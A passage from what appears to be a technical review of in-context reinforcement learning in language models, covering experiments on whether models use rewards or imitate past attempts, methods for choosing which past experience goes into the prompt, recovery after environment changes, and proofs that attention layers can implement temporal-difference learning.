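The last two columns show how often a new program had the same structure as the old one. With no past programs in the prompt, this happened in 0.7% of cases for the worst attempt and 1.1% for the best.

A Δ of 0.416 means that just showing the model the worst program made each of that program's tokens about 1.5 times as likely on average. Adding true rewards made the worst program less likely and the best one more likely, as reinforcement learning would, and flipping the rewards reversed both changes. The largest change from adding a reward was 0.058, or 14% of 0.416. Kwon and colleagues concluded that the model responds to the reward, but that the reward's effect is small compared with the effect of the attempt itself.

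The 14% figure compares a false reward with no reward. Δ for the worst program is 0.114 higher with a false reward than with a true one, which is 27% of the effect of showing the program. Showing the best program without a reward raised its copying rate from 1.1% to 1.8%, and adding a true reward produced a larger increase, to 3.0%. These rates are too small to support firm conclusions, and a second set of results in the same paper puts the copying rate for the best program with a flipped reward at 2.4%, not 1.6%.

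Position had a much larger effect than reward. When Kwon and colleagues moved the best attempt to the end of the record, the model copied it 13.2% of the time. With five extra copies of that attempt, the rate was 22.8%. The same changes never raised the rate for the worst attempt above 3.5%. If position worked by imitation alone, both rates should have risen. The model must also have responded to the high reward or to the better code, but the tests can't show which because none of them moved an attempt and changed its reward at the same time.

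Negative feedback did little to stop the copying. Even with an explicit instruction to try a meaningfully different direction, about 30% of new programs still matched an old one, almost twice the 16.3% that match without past attempts. Letting the model write a short thought first made more difference, raising how often it copied the best attempt from 3.0% to 5.7% and lowering how often it copied the worst from 2.5% to 1.3%. The standard prompts allowed only code, or a single action in ScienceWorld, so the results may understate how well the model can use its record of past attempts.

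### Corrupted attempts

Kwon and colleagues then damaged the past attempts to learn what makes them useful. In programs, they reordered the middle lines, spliced two attempts together, or inserted a random token that caused a syntax error. In ScienceWorld, they reordered or spliced the actions. They compared the damaged attempts with attempts from another task, random but valid actions or tokens, and independent attempts at the same task. ScienceWorld scores can fall below zero because fatal mistakes carry large penalties.

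| Contents of the record | MBPP+, average reward | ScienceWorld, average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at the task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| Attempts from an ICRL run | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| The same, reordered | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| The same, spliced | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| The same, with a token inserted | 0.242 | not tested |
| Attempts from another task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random actions or tokens | 0.102 | −68.2 |

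Damaging the attempts made no clear difference on either benchmark. Kwon and colleagues infer that the model uses the surface form of an attempt and not its meaning. The programming results don't justify that conclusion, because a damaged program still contains most of its useful lines. A model trained on large amounts of code can presumably recover the idea from a program with one stray token or from pieces of two working solutions, just as a reader who knows Python can.

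They also conclude that attempts must come from the same task. This holds on MBPP+, where attempts from another task halved the reward, but not on ScienceWorld. Attempts from another task did about as well there (−43.0) as those from an ICRL run on the task itself (−42.2), and the gap is far smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. Independent attempts at the same task did about ten points better than both. Kwon and colleagues note that ScienceWorld tasks share many of their actions and states, so the model can still learn from another task's record which commands the simulator accepts. Any record of the same game could apparently have given the model most of what it gained from its own record on ScienceWorld.

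### How much the negative results can support

The count of 14 reward-sensitive pairs is less decisive than it looks, because it is low partly as a result of how ties were counted. If true rewards tied with random or flipped ones, the pair counted as improving regardless of reward. If rewards had no effect and exact ties never occurred, true, random and flipped rewards would be equally likely to do best, and true rewards would win in at least a third of the 147 improved pairs, or about 49. They won in 14. Unless true rewards do harm, only frequent ties can explain such a low number.

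Ties are most likely on tasks that are too easy to separate the conditions. If one of the five past programs is correct and the model recognises it, every new program passes all the tests, whatever the rewards are. Tasks that the model already solves without a record also cannot show improvement. The stated rules don't assign a category to pairs that score exactly the same with true rewards as with independent attempts, but the totals cover all 360 pairs, so the 213 without improvement probably include many such tasks. The results differed in the runs with a growing record, where reward-sensitive cases made up half of the improvement on MBPP+.

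The average scores are also compatible with a real effect. On HumanEval+, the final pass rate was 3.7 percentage points higher with true rewards than with none, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.6 to 13.0. On MBPP+, true rewards beat random ones by 2.8 points, with an interval from −4.2 to 9.8. Kwon and colleagues describe these results as "indistinguishable", not as proof of no effect. If the true difference on MBPP+ were 2.8 points, detecting it reliably would take about twelve times as many tasks, assuming the same spread. Kwon and colleagues did not run this test on true against flipped rewards, where the difference should be largest.

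Language models can improve under random rewards even when an RL algorithm updates their weights. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical outputs with identical random rewards and got different results, so the outcome depended on what each model already knew. This weakens the argument that performance should fall to the baseline under false rewards if the process is reinforcement learning. It doesn't support Song and colleagues either, because it shows that a model can improve in a reinforcement learning setup without learning anything from the rewards.

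The form of the reward also matters. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical rewards in ScienceWorld with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success", the model did worse with flipped rewards than with true ones. This difference had not been visible with numbers.

Nobody appears to have replicated either study directly. The closest independent test came from Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *TR-ICRL*, six months before Kwon and colleagues' paper. In their method, a model practises on questions similar to the one it must answer. It answers each practice question eight times, and the most common answer serves as the presumed solution. A sentence is then added to the prompt saying whether the model was right, and the model writes feedback to itself before moving on. Qwen2.5-7B answered between 70% and 71.5% of the test questions correctly with these rewards, and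 generally less than 69% with spurious ones. The gap was larger on medical questions.

The model beat its baseline even with spurious rewards. This supports part of each account, since the practice helps whatever the reward and a correct reward adds to the benefit. The result doesn't settle the dispute about raw scores, because falsely telling the model that an answer is wrong also makes it write a false explanation, which misleads it further.

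### The parallel with labelled examples

Kwon and colleagues see their findings as repeating an older result about ordinary in-context learning. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 language models 16 worked examples of tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a review. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Other changes lowered performance more. It fell by 3 to 16 points in most cases when the example texts came from an unrelated source. When the labels were replaced with random English words, it fell by 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the label directly.

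A model trained on millions of reviews can already distinguish favourable ones from unfavourable ones. The examples in the prompt mainly show that the task is sentiment analysis and that the possible answers are "positive" and "negative", and wrongly labelled examples show this just as well. Kwon and colleagues compare rewards to these labels. A model that can read code can already judge to some extent which past programs are good, so a score adds little.

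The parallel with labelled examples is limited, because a random label replaces the answer, while a past program with a false score is still a complete attempt at the problem. It is therefore less surprising that false rewards do little harm. The parallel also explains only why a model might not need the information in rewards. It does not imply that a model cannot use it, and later work showed that models can use the information in labels.

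In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed all the labels in the examples, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative". Small models kept answering by the usual meaning of the words, while large ones followed the examples, so the accuracy of text-davinci-002 against the true labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Larger models also did much better when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", which can be learned only from the examples. Training to follow instructions helped with meaningless labels but made models less likely to follow reversed ones.

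These results suggest that the models Kwon and colleagues tested may have been too small. Their open models have four to nine billion parameters, their commercial ones are the companies' smaller versions, and they note that models above 100 billion remain untested. But there is no sharp size threshold. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested four base models from the Qwen3 family on reversed labels. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, was almost evenly split between the demonstrated label and the usual one. The largest, with 8 billion, assigned the demonstrated label nearly three times the probability of the usual one. An instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters fell in between, with the examples influencing it only slightly more than the words' meaning did. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with 1.2 and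 1.3 billion parameters learned reversed labels on some tasks.

The number of examples may matter as much as the size of the model. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. Wei and colleagues used 16 examples for each label. Kwon and colleagues showed at most 10 past attempts in their performance tests, whereas Song and colleagues allowed up to 50 in the Game of 24 and made room for at least 32 in mathematics. Ten attempts may be too few, because a noisy score needs many repetitions before it outweighs a model's own judgement.

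Some of what Kwon and colleagues found about position had also been found earlier for labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models learn from labels, even for entirely new tasks, but give more weight to examples near the end of the prompt and never fully overcome the preferences they acquired in pretraining. If rewards work the same way, a model would use them unevenly, and least when it already has a strong preference about which attempt is best.

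Some language models match UCB1 on bandits whose options have meaningless names, which shows that they can use rewards, since they have nothing else to guide them. Kwon and colleagues tested the opposite case, where the model can judge an attempt by reading it. The unseen abstracts are closer to the bandit, and Song and colleagues found the most persistent improvement on them. Both studies may therefore be right about their own tasks.

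### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A decisive test needs a task in which the text of an attempt gives no clue to its reward, which can be arranged with two opposite reward rules. Suppose a model writes product descriptions, and the reward rises with the number of concrete examples in half of the runs and falls with it in the other half. Both groups begin with the same past descriptions, and only the scores differ. The new descriptions in the two groups will diverge if the model learns from rewards and stay alike if it only imitates. Neither the model's preferences nor its knowledge of the subject could produce the difference. This applies Run and Ding's behavioural test to open-ended writing.

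To measure how much of an improvement the rewards cause, experimenters would need to compare three further conditions with identical attempts: true scores, the same scores shuffled among the attempts, and no scores. Shuffling preserves the range and average of the scores, whereas replacing them with zeros would falsely imply that every attempt scored zero. The experimenters should judge the latest attempt instead of the best so far, allow the model to reason before it answers, and vary both the size of the model and the number of attempts, from a few to at least 50. If the reinforcement learning account is right, the advantage of true scores should grow as the record gets longer, at least until the model nears the best possible score. Under the imitation account, performance should remain similar in all three conditions.

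Song and colleagues' test with unseen abstracts could check whether the rewards cause the improvement if it were changed slightly, so that each draft carried another draft's reward. If the score still rose to 0.59, the model would have been making the abstracts longer by rewriting them, without learning from the rewards. If the score stayed near Self-Refine's 0.45, the rewards would be the cause of the improvement.

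## Which past experience should go into the prompt?

A model that learns only from its context must reread its record of past attempts at every decision. Suppose an agent makes 40 attempts, each of which takes one model call and adds 1,000 tokens to the record. If the prompt always contains every earlier attempt, the model reads 780,000 tokens of history in total. If it contains only the latest 12, the model reads 402,000. Long records can also exceed the maximum context length or make useful attempts hard to find among irrelevant ones.

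Run and Ding therefore treat the choice of context as a decision in its own right. They define the value of an item c in the context C as

E[Q(s, a | C)] − E[Q(s, a | C without c)],

where Q is the expected future reward from the action a that the model chooses in state s. An item is worth including if the model chooses better with it than without it, and by enough to justify its tokens. No practical system can calculate this for every item before acting, so developers use substitutes, such as how recent an attempt is, how well it scored or how closely it resembles the present situation.

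### Raw attempts and best attempts

The simplest method keeps whole transcripts and drops the oldest when the context is full. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with other kinds of memory, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent attempted each task in WebArena, a set of working websites, five times in a row, and played three text adventures for 50 episodes each. The table gives the success rate on the fifth attempt for WebArena and the average score over all episodes for the games.

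| Memory | WebArena | Library | Zork 1 | Zork 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 10.0 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| Raw transcripts | 43.0% | 13.2 | 22.9 | 1.0 |
| Procedures drawn from successes | 40.3% | 12.7 | 38.8 | 1.9 |
| Written reflections (Reflexion) | 42.1% | 15.4 | 26.1 | 1.4 |

Every kind of memory helped on average, but none was always best. Keeping only successes, rewritten as general procedures, worked well in Zork 1 but badly on WebArena's shopping site, where the agent succeeded 22.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% without memory and 33.2% with raw transcripts. Because the successes were also rewritten, the comparison does not isolate the effect of discarding failures. A memory of successes is empty until the first success and contains no warnings about dead ends. Li and colleagues also found that agents with raw transcripts or these procedures stopped improving early in the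 games, which they attribute to the agents repeating established patterns instead of exploring.

Discarding failures helped in the label-learning experiments, where each correct guess revealed the right label for its text. But a single success in a long game may depend on luck or include many useless steps.

### Retrieving similar experience

With retrieval, an agent can store far more than it reads at any one time. Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, built a retrieval system, RA-DT, around a small decision model. A decision transformer predicts the next action from the recent steps and a target for the total reward still to come. At test time, a high target steers it towards actions that led to high rewards in its training data. RA-DT adds an external memory, which is empty at the start of a new task and gains one episode at a time. Before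 each action:

1. An embedding network converts the latest steps into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar stretches of play.
2. The system finds the stored stretches with the closest vectors. Each one comes with the steps that followed it, so the model can see what happened next.
3. It ranks these matches again by similarity + α × return, where the return is the total reward of the episode that the stretch came from. Both quantities are on a scale from 0 to 1.
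4. The transformer reads the top matches through additional attention layers and predicts an action.

With α = 1, a stretch of a poor episode (return 0.2) scores 1.1 if its similarity is 0.9. A stretch of the best episode with a similarity of only 0.7 scores 1.7, so it ranks higher.

On grid tasks such as Dark Room and Key-to-Door, RA-DT outperformed Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, even though its context held 50 steps and theirs held two full episodes, or 200 to 2,000 steps. Using BERT, a general language model, as the embedding network worked almost as well as using a network trained on the same kind of task.

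The results were weaker on simulated robots and video games. RA-DT scored higher than the other methods on new tasks, but no method improved from one episode to the next, so its higher scores there are not evidence of learning by trial and error.

### Predicting which attempts the model can do without

Li, Zhang and Chandra (2026), in *Downstream-Aware Context Selection for Online In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, try to estimate usefulness directly. They train a small network to predict how much harm it would do to remove part of the record. One of their tests is a driving simulator in which GPT-4o chooses among five actions, such as slowing down or changing lanes. There, the network learns to predict

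log(1 + KL(full ‖ reduced)),

where KL measures how far the model's action probabilities with the reduced record depart from those with the full one. In ScienceWorld, the network instead predicts the drop in the final score.

The record holds the latest 20 interactions. At each decision, five trained copies of the network rank the interactions by how much harm removing each one would do, and the combined ranking sets the order of deletion, least harmful first. The method deletes interactions in this order to produce records of 19, 18, and so on down to 10. It uses the smallest record whose predicted harm stays below a threshold, or all 20 interactions if none qualifies. It then shortens the text by writing each repeated passage once and replacing the other copies with references.

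These are the results for GPT-4.1 mini on 18 ScienceWorld tasks with 40 rounds each:

| Record | Tokens per run | Best score so far | Mean score, rounds 19–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 20 | 283,000 | 95.5 | 74.3 |
| Latest 12 | 194,000 | 96.1 | 76.0 |
| 12 most similar | 218,000 | 94.8 | 69.4 |
| Learned selection | 135,000 | 96.1 | 74.2 |

Learned selection used 52% fewer tokens than the full record without clearly changing the score. Choosing the latest 12 attempts gave the highest mean score and choosing the 12 most similar gave the lowest, so more elaborate selection did not improve play.

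In the later rounds, the learned method used 57% fewer tokens than simply including the latest 12 attempts, but most of that saving came from removing repeated text. When the researchers also removed repeated text from the latest 12 attempts, the difference fell to 7.6%. In the driving tests, the method saved 23% to 26% of tokens with little change in safety, comfort or efficiency, but keeping only the most recent interactions achieved more than half of that saving. The totals also leave out training the selector, which for ScienceWorld required 1,540 labelled examples based on repeated runs of the game.

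### Written lessons

A written lesson can replace a long transcript with a few sentences. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version. A language model attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the transcript, the score and any earlier lessons, then writes down what went wrong and what to do instead. The next attempt starts from the beginning with this lesson in the prompt. The limit on stored lessons is usually between one and three.

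Shinn and colleagues tested this method with GPT-3 on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. The agent reflected and started again if it got the same response to the same action more than three times in a row, or if it took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of trials, it solved 130 of 134 tasks, which they report as a gain of 22 percentage points over an agent that started again without reflecting. A task counted as solved if any trial succeeded.

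A more direct test of the lesson's value used questions about Wikipedia articles. Adding a written reflection to the latest transcript improved accuracy by 8 percentage points over the transcript alone.

The later results in the first table are less favourable to reflections, which did no better than raw transcripts on WebArena. On its map site, the agent with reflections succeeded 27.3% of the time on the fifth attempt, compared with 31.3% without any memory. Li and colleagues attribute this to misleading reflections. If a reflection misdiagnoses a failure and the transcript has been left out, nothing in the next prompt can reveal the mistake.

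Reflexion's lessons come from repeated attempts at one task. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) tests whether lessons also help on tasks the agent has not yet tried. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the actor, attempts three or five tasks of the same type once each. A second copy, the reflector, reads the transcripts and rewrites the actor's general instructions. The actor then attempts new tasks, and the process repeats for ten turns.

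They also trained the reflector with rewards. The reflector proposes several sets of instructions, the actor replays the same small batch of tasks with each set, and each set's reward is the actor's success rate. The test used types of task absent from this training. The rows below show success rates in per cent. The first two are from ALFWorld, and the others from MiniHack, a collection of small grid games.

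| Task type | Initial prompt | Untrained, 3 tasks | Trained, 3 tasks | Untrained, 5 tasks | Trained, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool and Place | 13.3 | 42.4 | 49.2 | 38.8 | 48.0 |
| Pick Two | 27.7 | 34.6 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 41.2 |
| Dark | 35.0 | 48.4 | 51.9 | 42.8 | 48.1 |
| Read | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.4 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| PutOn | 24.8 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 34.1 |
| Zap | 10.4 | 18.8 | 14.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 |

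The table probably overstates the gains over the initial prompt. Each run produced ten prompts, and the researchers reported the best one's score on the same tasks they used to pick it. If all ten were as good as the initial prompt, the best of ten noisy scores would still be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. For Read, where the initial prompt's score had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, luck alone could raise 29.1% to about 39%, roughly the trained reflector's result. Luck cannot explain the much larger gain on Cool and Place, where the reflector's prompt included an instruction for the actor to look for a fridge.

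Comparing the trained and untrained reflectors is fairer, because both had ten chances. The trained one did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. Training transferred less reliably between the two collections. Shalev and colleagues trained reflectors on MiniHack and tested them on all six ALFWorld task types. The version given five transcripts at a time beat the untrained reflector on four types, but the version given three did worse than the untrained reflector on all six.

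Raw transcripts can also help on tasks other than the ones they record. Li and colleagues tested this on WebArena by letting the agent use only memories of different tasks. Transcripts raised the success rate from 37% to 48% on a shop's administration site and from 36% to 50% on a discussion forum, but by only half a percentage point on GitLab, a site for managing code.

### Adapting outside the prompt

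A system can also learn from its record without asking the language model to interpret it. Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning (JitRL), the method that Li and colleagues propose, stores each past state and action with the discounted total reward that followed. A language model supplies the reward for each step after the episode ends. In a new state s, JitRL retrieves similar past states and calculates

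advantage of a = average return after action a − average return after all actions,

using only the retrieved cases. It adds β times this advantage to the model's own score for the action, where β sets the strength of the correction. An action with no record sometimes receives a bonus, which encourages exploration.

In one example, the agent has to find customer reviews on a shop's administration site. The model gives "Catalog" a score of 0.90 and "Marketing", the correct section, 0.70. If these were the only choices, it would pick "Catalog" 55% of the time. The correction changes the scores to 0.40 and 1.40, so the model would pick "Marketing" 73% of the time.

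JitRL reached 51.4% on the fifth attempt at WebArena tasks, compared with 43.0% for raw transcripts, and had the highest average score in all three games. To find out whether the retrieved information or the correction mattered more, Li and colleagues also tested putting the same information in the prompt. On the administration site, average success was 47.9% with raw transcripts, 48.4% with the retrieved information in the prompt and 52.3% with the correction. On the forum, the figures were 53.0%, 54.6% and 57.6%. On both sites, most of the gain came from applying the information by formula rather than putting it in the prompt.

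JitRL cost about $290, compared with $230 for raw transcripts and roughly $9,900 for a method that updates the weights. JitRL can choose only among actions the language model proposes, and its estimates depend on the rewards that another model assigns.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, attach a bandit algorithm to the model instead. When the model is about to choose a tool, OLIVIA reads its hidden state, a vector u that summarises the task and the steps so far. It scores each tool a by

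θₐ · u + α√(uᵀAₐ⁻¹u),

and picks the highest. The first term predicts the reward. The second, as in UCB, is larger when the tool has little record in similar situations. After each choice, OLIVIA updates θₐ and Aₐ for that tool only, and the language model stays frozen.

In seven of eight comparisons, across four sets of tool-use tasks and two small language models, OLIVIA did better than a text memory rewritten after every episode. With Qwen3-4B on one benchmark, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and unnecessary tools, was 0.366, compared with 0.307 for the text memory and 0.272 without adaptation. But OLIVIA's reward after each step indicates whether the chosen tool belongs to the reference solution, and few agents in ordinary use would have such precise feedback.

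JitRL and OLIVIA keep the model's weights frozen, but a separate algorithm does much of the learning. Their results show that a record of rewards is useful, but they don't show that a language model can learn from it on its own.

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) moves the experience from the prompt into the weights. The agent first attempts a task repeatedly with its earlier attempts in context. The researchers then ask a model that can see the whole experience what it would do at each point in the recorded attempts, and they train a copy that can't see the experience to give the same answers. These new actions are never carried out, so the training needs no further interaction with the environment.

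| Method | 749 software tasks solved | Six text games, average score |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Experience in context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Training to copy the recorded attempts | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |

After distillation, the model kept 65% of the gain from context on the software tasks and 93% on the games, with no record in the prompt. A conventional reinforcement learning run solved 17.7% of the software tasks with 9.6 times as many attempts. These results come from the tasks that supplied the experience, and the software records included a successful attempt. They therefore measure how well the weights retain solutions more than how well the model handles new problems.

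### When old evidence becomes wrong

All of these choices are harder when the environment changes. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and option B with probability 0.3, and these probabilities swap after round 50. The record alternates between the options so that both are tried equally often. The table shows the expected average rewards.

| After round | A, whole record | B, whole record | A, last 10 rounds | B, last 10 rounds |
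|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 56 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 120 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

B has the higher recent average within six rounds of the swap, but it takes more than 50 rounds to have the higher average over the whole record. The recent average is noisier, though. Just before the swap, it covers five tries of each option, so the wrong option would lead about 5% of the time and tie another 10% of the time. With the whole record, the wrong option would lead only about 0.1% of the time.

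A greedy agent faces a worse problem, because it stops collecting evidence about B. If it has mostly chosen A, A's average over the whole record drifts down from 0.7 towards 0.3 but never falls below B's old average of 0.3, so in expectation the agent never switches. Forgetting old rounds, for example by using a ten-round window, helps only if the agent also keeps exploring, because otherwise the window soon contains no tries of B.

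More complex memories can have the same weakness. The formulas in RA-DT, JitRL and OLIVIA give no extra weight to recent experience, so high returns from before a change can keep supporting an action that no longer works. Run and Ding warn that written lessons are especially risky because the advice can sound just as authoritative after it has become wrong. The outdated evidence was accurate when the agent recorded it, unlike deliberately corrupted feedback.

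Deleting all old experience doesn't always work either. If A and B swap back at round 100, the first 50 rounds become useful again. An agent that had kept a separate record for each set of payoffs could recover as soon as it recognised that the old payoffs had returned.

Few experiments have tested recovery so far. Llama's recovery after the unannounced map change in Frozen Lake shows that a model can overcome an outdated record on small grids, and Run and Ding regard it as a proof of concept. They argue that most tests in the field measure performance on new but unchanging tasks, which provides little evidence about recovery. A fair test has to keep the old evidence in the context after the change, because a fresh context makes the changed environment just another new task.

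They propose several measures:

- Recovery time is the number of rounds after a change until average reward reaches a chosen share of the best possible.
- Post-shift area is the total reward over a fixed number of rounds after the change, so it also reflects how far performance fell.
- Dynamic regret compares the agent with a policy that always knows the current best action.
- Stale-context sensitivity is the drop in performance when experimenters add outdated evidence to a valid context.

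In the two-option example, an agent that always chooses A and one that always chooses B each earn 50 on average over 100 rounds, so neither has any regret relative to the best single option. A policy that switches at the right moment earns 70, so both agents have a dynamic regret of 20.

Run and Ding recommend testing whether the choice of context causes slow recovery by repeating the same changes with the full record, only the recent part, a record cut exactly at the change, and learned retrieval. If the model recovers quickly only with the cut record, the old evidence was slowing it down. Training may also have to change, because Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learned from records in which the task stayed the same, so they saw no examples of evidence becoming outdated.

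## What does the network compute when it learns from context?

Moeini and colleagues count a model as doing in-context reinforcement learning only if its forward pass carries out a reinforcement learning algorithm. To prove this for a particular model, researchers would have to show that a transformer can carry out such an algorithm, that training produces weights that implement it, and that the trained model uses it when it acts. Most proofs address the first two points, for networks much simpler than a language model.

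### How one attention layer can perform a learning step

The algorithm in most of these proofs is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. A list of numbers φ describes the state, and the estimated value is w·φ, the sum of these numbers after multiplying each by a coefficient in w. Suppose the agent moves from a state described by φ to one described by φ′ and receives a reward r. The TD error is

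δ = r + γw·φ′ − w·φ,

where γ is the discount factor. It compares the old estimate, w·φ, with a better-informed one from a step later. If δ is positive, the step went better than expected, and the algorithm raises the estimate for the starting state. Over n recorded steps, the update is

w ← w + (α/n) Σ δφ,

where α is the step size. In a transformer with frozen weights, the coefficients w have to be part of the input or of the network's internal activity.

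*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) puts w in the input. The prompt is a grid of numbers in which each recorded step has a column containing φ, γφ′ and r. A final column contains 1 and the current w. The attention layer scores each recorded column against the final one, then adds a score-weighted combination of the recorded columns to the final column. The paper uses linear attention, which uses the scores directly as weights, whereas ordinary attention first converts them into positive weights that add up to 1. The weights in linear attention can therefore be negative, as TD errors often are.

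One fixed matrix determines which numbers the layer multiplies together to get a score. If it pairs φ with −w, γφ′ with w, and r with 1, the score is

−w·φ + w·γφ′ + r,

which is exactly δ. A second fixed matrix copies φ from each recorded column and multiplies it by α. The layer multiplies each copy by its column's score, averages the results and adds them to w. This completes the TD update, and neither matrix depends on the task.

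As an example, suppose there are two states, X with φ = (1, 0) and Y with φ = (0, 1), so the two coefficients in w are the estimated values of X and Y. Here w = (0, 0.5), γ = 0.9 and α = 1. The agent has moved from X to Y without a reward, then from Y to the end of the episode with a reward of 1.

| Recorded step | φ | γφ′ | r | Score (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to Y | (1, 0) | (0, 0.9) | 0 | 0 + 0.45 + 0 = 0.45 |
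| Y to the end | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | −0.5 + 0 + 1 = 0.5 |

The average of 0.45 × (1, 0) and 0.5 × (0, 1) is (0.225, 0.25), so the layer changes w to (0.225, 0.75). The estimate for X rises even though leaving X earned nothing, because X led to a state with a positive estimate.

*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier construction that does not need w in the input. It starts from w = 0 and performs one TD step per layer. Each layer replaces the reward in every recorded column with that step's TD error, while the final column builds up the estimated value of the state the experimenter asks about.

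The same example shows why depth matters. Starting from w = (0, 0), the TD errors equal the rewards, 0 and 1, so the first layer produces (0, 0.5) and the second produces (0.225, 0.75). X gets no value until the second layer because information about a reward moves back one state per layer. If every state has its own coefficient, the value of any state L or more steps before Y is still zero after L layers.

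*One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the construction to a non-linear form of attention, using two attention heads per layer. The estimated value of a state then depends on its similarity to the recorded states and need not be a linear function of φ. All the estimates are off by the same constant, which does not change how the states rank. The attention uses exponentials, as in language models, but still leaves out the division that makes the weights add up to 1.

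Lin, Bai and Mei (2023) prove in *Transformers as Decision Makers* that transformers can also approximate LinUCB and Thompson sampling for bandits whose rewards are a linear function of each option's features, and UCB-VI, an extension of UCB to MDPs. In their constructions for the two bandit algorithms, the number of layers grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. For UCB-VI, the network has 2H + 8 layers, where H is the number of steps per episode, and the number of attention heads grows with HS²A, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The 9 × 9 Dark Room would need 48 layers, and HS²A would be about 656,000. No practical network has nearly that many heads, so a working Dark Room model can't be using this construction. The proof shows that this size is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

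### What training finds

Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer linear-attention network to estimate values on 4,000 randomly generated variations of Boyan's chain, a small standard test problem. Training could change every entry of the network's matrices, and the learned matrices closely matched the TD construction, apart from an overall scale. The network could have implemented another method, residual gradient, but training did not produce it. The network also did not learn TD when every task had the same transition probabilities or the same features.

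This experiment trained the network's weights with a form of TD learning, so the result doesn't show that a network trained another way, for example to choose actions, would learn the same method.

The accompanying proof is narrower than the experiment. For a single layer and averaged training updates, Wang and colleagues prove that training never leaves a certain set of weights, which includes those for TD learning, once it has entered, but they do not prove that it enters. Also, when a single layer starts from w = 0, its TD errors are just the rewards, as in the example. The proof therefore does not cover learning from the estimated value of a later state, which distinguishes TD learning from averaging rewards.

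Liang and Lai prove that training converges if the weights start close enough to the right ones and the training tasks are varied enough. But their network has less to learn on its own, because every training step compares its output with the exact result of SARSA, a TD method that estimates the value of each action in each state, and reduces the difference. After training on 5,000 random MDPs with nine states and four actions, the parts of the matrices that matter matched the construction with a cosine similarity of 1.000. Those parts started from small random values, so training succeeded under weaker conditions than the proof requires.

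The network performs only the learning step. A separate program uses the current w to choose actions. It usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but acts at random 10% of the time. After 20 steps, the program puts the new record and w into the prompt, and the network returns an updated w. Repeating this cycle improves the policy, whereas the networks in the work by Wang and colleagues and by He and colleagues only estimate the value of a fixed policy.

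Liang and Lai then gave the frozen network a task unlike its training tasks. On a 3 × 3 grid, the agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one without entering the centre square, a cliff that sends it back to the start with a penalty. One move in ten is random. After 100 updates, or 2,000 steps of experience, the agent reached the goal in 4.56 steps on average, the same as SARSA itself. The best possible policy took 4.50 steps and a random policy 52.84. The result confirms that the network learned the update rule and not the training tasks. This is expected, because a network whose weights match the formula should behave like SARSA on any task with the same number of features.

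The type of attention made a large difference. The table gives the average discounted return on 100 new random MDPs after training on 5,000 tasks.

| Learner | One head | Two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 0.404 | not tested |
| ReLU attention | 0.219 | 0.402 |
| Softmax attention | 0.110 | 0.136 |
| SARSA itself | 0.403 | – |

ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero, so one head loses every negative TD error. Two heads can recover them because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Softmax attention, which ordinary language models use, cannot represent the update exactly, and it approximated the update poorly with one or two heads. More heads could give a better approximation. However, Wang and colleagues found that TD learning emerged in softmax networks trained to estimate values, so the difficulty may be specific to copying SARSA's exact update.

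The prompt also has to contain the right quantities. Liang and Lai's second construction is for actor-critic learning, which updates a policy and a value estimate together. Its prompt includes a precalculated term that shows how to make each chosen action more likely. When they replaced this term with the action's raw features, the average return levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.39 for the original prompt.

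### Why training on right answers produces random choices

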